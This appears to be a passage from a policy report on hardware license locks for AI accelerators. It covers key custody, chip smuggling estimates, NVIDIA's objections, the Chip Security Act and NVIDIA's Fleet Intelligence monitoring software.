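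In the second row, the issuer's key means the license key, the model-signing key or the decryption keys, depending on the design. A leaked update key would be worse for a replaceable-key enclave, because a thief could install a new public key on any chip. In the last row, the copied weights would also run on any accelerator made without a lock, whichever design the locked chips used.

Licenses work best against chip theft, and key release does nothing to address it. But key release is the only one of the four that helps against model theft. The replaceable key mainly improves honest owners' chips, because those are the ones that receive updates.

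### Combining them

A chip could check licenses and signatures while also keeping models encrypted. For AI that runs on customers' own machines, Microsoft similarly recommends combining attestation, which shows whether the machine is trustworthy, with signatures, which show where the model came from. Without signatures, an approved machine could load a tampered model, and without attestation, a genuine model could end up on a compromised machine.

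Suppose an accelerator has a burned-in update key and an enclave that stores the current license key and model-signing key. Developers encrypt their weights and release the decryption keys from their own servers. Thieves who take the accelerator from a truck can't run anything on it without a license. If they take it from a data center along with the disks beside it, the weights on those disks are encrypted.

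The main advantage is that no single secret gives access to everything. A leaked update key would unlock the chips but wouldn't decrypt any models, because the decryption keys are on the developers' servers. Someone with an extracted device key might trick a developer's server into releasing a model, but couldn't use that key to unlock other stolen chips, which check licenses with a public key. This separation would fail if the license check relied on the same device secret as attestation, so designers should keep the two independent.

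The license keys would also have to expire, because stolen chips may never receive an update. Unmitigated Risk favors short-lived, constantly renewed credentials over long-lived ones that somebody has to revoke. Its author's certificate system issues seven-day certificates. On that schedule, the update key would have to approve 52 license keys a year.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two more additions. An issuer could renew a license only after auditors receive evidence that the chip's past use followed the rules, which might help with diverted chips. The chip could also sit in an enclosure that permanently disables it when someone tries to break in, before the intruder can reach any secrets. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is already building physical protection into the back of the silicon.

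False alarms could make a self-disabling enclosure expensive. If one in 10,000 enclosures disabled its chip by mistake each year, a fleet of a million H100s would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. That is small compared with the fleet's $30 billion value, but losing even one chip would be a significant loss for a laboratory that has only a few.

NVIDIA's GPUs already have the attestation and encryption that a combined design needs. They lack a license or model check that the owner can't turn off, and a fuse might not be enough to make one compulsory. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher with physical access changed supposedly locked fuses on a mining card that uses the same silicon as the A100, restoring memory and computing power that NVIDIA had disabled. Blowing more fuses on that card could remove restrictions,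 and the researcher argues that it should only ever be able to add them.

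## Who would hold the key, and does any law or product require it?

No accelerator on sale appears to need a license from an outside party, so nobody holds a key like this yet. American law doesn't require one either. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was preparing to pass in early December 2026, would make exporters check where their chips are, but a chip that went missing would still work.

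Anyone who did want a lock would have to choose who issues the approvals, and the best choice depends on whom the lock is meant to stop.

### Possible key holders

If theft is the only worry, the buyer can hold the key, so no outsider can shut down the buyer's data centers. But a smuggler who orders chips is also a buyer, so stopping smugglers requires a key holder who can refuse the owner.

| Key holder | Abuse | Error | Coercion |
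|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Cuts off customers who also buy from rivals, or charges for renewals | An outage stops every customer's chips | Its home government orders it to cut off a country |
| Model developer | Refuses to sign competitors' models | Signs a dangerous model | A government orders it to sign or refuse |
| One government | Uses licenses as leverage in a trade dispute | A budget or staffing failure halts renewals | A foreign power bribes or threatens officials |
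| Several states | A majority cuts off a minority | Slow procedures delay renewals | A powerful state leans on smaller ones |

The chipmaker is the easiest choice technically, because it already signs the firmware for every chip it sells. But it earns money from every sale, including sales to customers who later divert the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* reports that, until US prosecutors brought charges in 2025, NVIDIA and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued there was no chip smuggling. A key holder that doubted smuggling was happening would probably refuse few licenses.

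A model developer could reasonably hold the key for the chips in its own data centers. It would be a poor keyholder for everyone else's chips, since it would be approving its competitors' products.

A government has better reasons to refuse a smuggler, but foreign customers would be subject to its changes of policy. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes how the Trump administration cleared sales of NVIDIA's H200 accelerator to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A government that held the key might also charge for permission to operate the chips. Licenses could also lapse because of an administrative failure. In autumn 2025, much of the US government closed for 43 days because Congress hadn't agreed on funding. If chips had needed a new license every few days, they would have stopped working around the world unless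 the staff who signed the licenses had stayed on the job.

Several states could share the key through quorum signing, but the number of signatures required is then a political choice. If three of five states must sign, any three can approve a forbidden project or block renewals for the other two. Requiring four signatures makes improper approvals harder but lets any two states block a license. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, would have only two options. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centers. If one signature is enough, each can approve its own chips, so the lock restrains neither.

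Longer licenses would soften a veto by giving a country months to negotiate before its chips stopped, but they would also let a country that was cheating keep using its chips for those months.

### The case for a switch

Proponents want more than protection from theft. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public research program, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype of the Guarantee Processor described earlier. It would mainly let owners prove facts about how they use their chips, such as how much computation went into a model. It could optionally enforce rules too, for example by blocking training above a certain size unless the developer had a license.

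Part of their argument is that a government that can't tell how exported chips are used may restrict sales to whole countries, while one with reliable guarantees could allow wider sales. Recent events give this some support. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. An American reseller told Martin that this added compliance requirements for honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks. The reseller said the company would adopt tracking software if that helped get its sales approved.

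A license system would also let the rules change after the chips are sold. A chip designed in 2027 could still be running in 2040, and nobody knows which uses of AI will look dangerous by then. The issuer could set new conditions at the next renewal without changing the public key in the chip.

For agreements between states, a lock has an advantage over inspections because it can interrupt a violation. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a country secretly starts one on 100,000 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the run takes 29 days. An inspector who visits once a year would probably arrive after it had finished. With weekly licenses, the country would complete at most a quarter of the run before its chips stopped, provided the issuer found out in time to refuse the first renewal.

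The lock can't restrain a country that trains AI models on chips that lack it. China has its own chipmakers, including Huawei, so an agreement with China would have to cover their chips too.

### How many chips are smuggled

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page arguing for the bill, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. A 2025 CNAS report has the same median estimate for the number of chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even the low end equals the 10,000 chips that Petrie's design aims to keep out of unauthorized use.

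NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That comparison covers only known cases, so it is weak evidence about undetected smuggling.

NVIDIA no longer denies that smuggling happens. On December 1, after nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning in Congress, Huang conceded under oath that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times. He maintained that NVIDIA had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

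Records from five US cases describe chips reaching China through legitimate-looking companies, relabeled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Since 2024, American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Justice Department now leads that investigation. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

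### NVIDIA's objections and the Clipper chip

In an August 2025 post against kill switches, NVIDIA compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It listed CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its GPUs, and warned that a built-in switch would help hackers. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest, since the Trump administration was planning a waiver to let some of its exports resume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

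The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators listen in. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The check that should have prevented this was only 16 bits long, so a false value had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes the Chip Security Act, describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor, which is nearly the reverse of what Blaze showed. It also says that only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

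A kill switch's lock could fail in the same way and no longer restrain the people who have the device. But a leaked license key does not reveal anyone's data, whereas leaked Clipper keys would have exposed honest users' private calls.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location checks it supports are unlike Clipper because they need no new hardware, can't read data and involve no secret algorithm. A burned-in license check would need new hardware, but it could also work without reading data or using a secret algorithm.

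### Objections to a published design with shared custody

The complaint about secret backdoors would mostly no longer apply if the designers published the whole circuit, the chip held only a public key, and several independent organizations shared the private key. Ammann and Dalrymple also want an open design, so that outside researchers can check it for hidden functions. Buyers would still have to trust that the factory built what the designers published, since few could afford to take chips apart to check.

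The warning about hackers is partly right. An attacker could knock out the service that delivers licenses, and every chip would then stop when its allowance ran out. A thief with the private key could unlock chips but not stop them, because a license design has no "off" command to forge. Shared custody of the key helps if one organization goes offline, but not if they all receive requests through the same website.

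The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of a risk to life if chips used in health care or critical infrastructure stop and the surrounding systems have no backup. NVIDIA somewhat overstates the problem by also listing game consoles and casino machines, which a rule for data center chips wouldn't affect. But a hospital may depend on an AI service in a distant data center without knowing whose license keeps it running.

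NVIDIA's two other objections still hold. Publishing the design or dividing the private key wouldn't make a flaw in the burned-in check repairable. The owner would also depend on someone else's approval, which is the purpose of the lock. A licensed chip is more like a car that needs a new code from the dealer every few days, so the parking brake comparison isn't quite right. A buyer could knowingly accept this arrangement in return for a lower price or easier export approval, but would still lose the use of the chip if the codes stopped.

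### China's questions and foreign buyers

NVIDIA published its post days after China's internet regulator summoned the company on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, and NVIDIA reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it.

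By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This was mainly because American export rules blocked the best chips and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. Fears of a kill switch mattered less. Still, the episode suggests even a proposal for controls can give a foreign government a reason, or an excuse, to reject a product.

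There is little evidence from other countries. Industry executives told Hindustan Times that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would give more of the market to Chinese competitors. The reseller with Malaysian customers was willing to accept tracking. These reactions were all to tracking, and a chip that could be disabled would presumably worry buyers much more.

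### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has wanted something closer to a kill switch since at least May 2025, when PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* described his plan for a bill that would track AI chips and potentially prevent them from starting up in restricted countries.

The Chip Security Act, introduced the same month with Foster's support, was milder. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that an early Senate version would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

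The House text of June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more cautious. It would have the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent abroad, to verify whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism could time a chip's replies to a trusted server, but it needn't be electronic. Regular inspections would also qualify, as would statements from a reliable American company that it still controls all its chips.

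The text adds that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". It also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But not directing the department to require kill switches doesn't prohibit it from doing so, and the same part of the text leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

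The bill could also lead to stronger measures. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the department would study methods of preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips, and it could then require better mechanisms on exports. Officials might argue that a license check qualifies because it prevents unauthorized use. Chipmakers could reply that Congress was thinking of diversion and had specifically said it wasn't asking for kill switches. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and any requirement based on a study finished then would have to come by the end of 2030.

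None of this would help with a theft like the one in Oakland, because the text doesn't direct the department to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The department could also waive them if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to put the Act into the annual defense bill. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said the Act had changed little. Congressional leaders hadn't yet released the text, so the public couldn't confirm that the kill-switch clause had survived. The defense bill also still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

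According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors and have each chip verify its own license. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress by then. It is still an open question who would issue the licenses and whether the check would use a burned-in key.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

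The customer installs a small program on each server. According to NVIDIA's technical description from May 2026, the program requests an attestation from the GPU, and an NVIDIA service checks it daily or on request. The system estimates location from communication delays and other technical data, according to EconoTimes.

The software can't lock a GPU. NVIDIA's first announcement, in December 2025, said that the software only reads data and can't change how a GPU operates. The company repeated that its GPUs have no kill switch in a statement quoted in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*.

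Even so, NVIDIA's position has shifted. In August 2025 it rejected comparisons between kill switches and phone-tracking features, arguing that the phone features are optional and the user controls them. Fleet Intelligence was optional at launch but is now mandatory for these cloud companies.

The software's coverage has gaps. It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Its attestation feature works on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. On Hopper chips, an auditor would have to rely more on what the customer's own server reported.

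NVIDIA can enforce the requirement only through commercial pressure, such as refusing to sell a customer more chips, and it hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If a smuggler removed the program, the missing reports might alert NVIDIA, but the GPUs would keep running.
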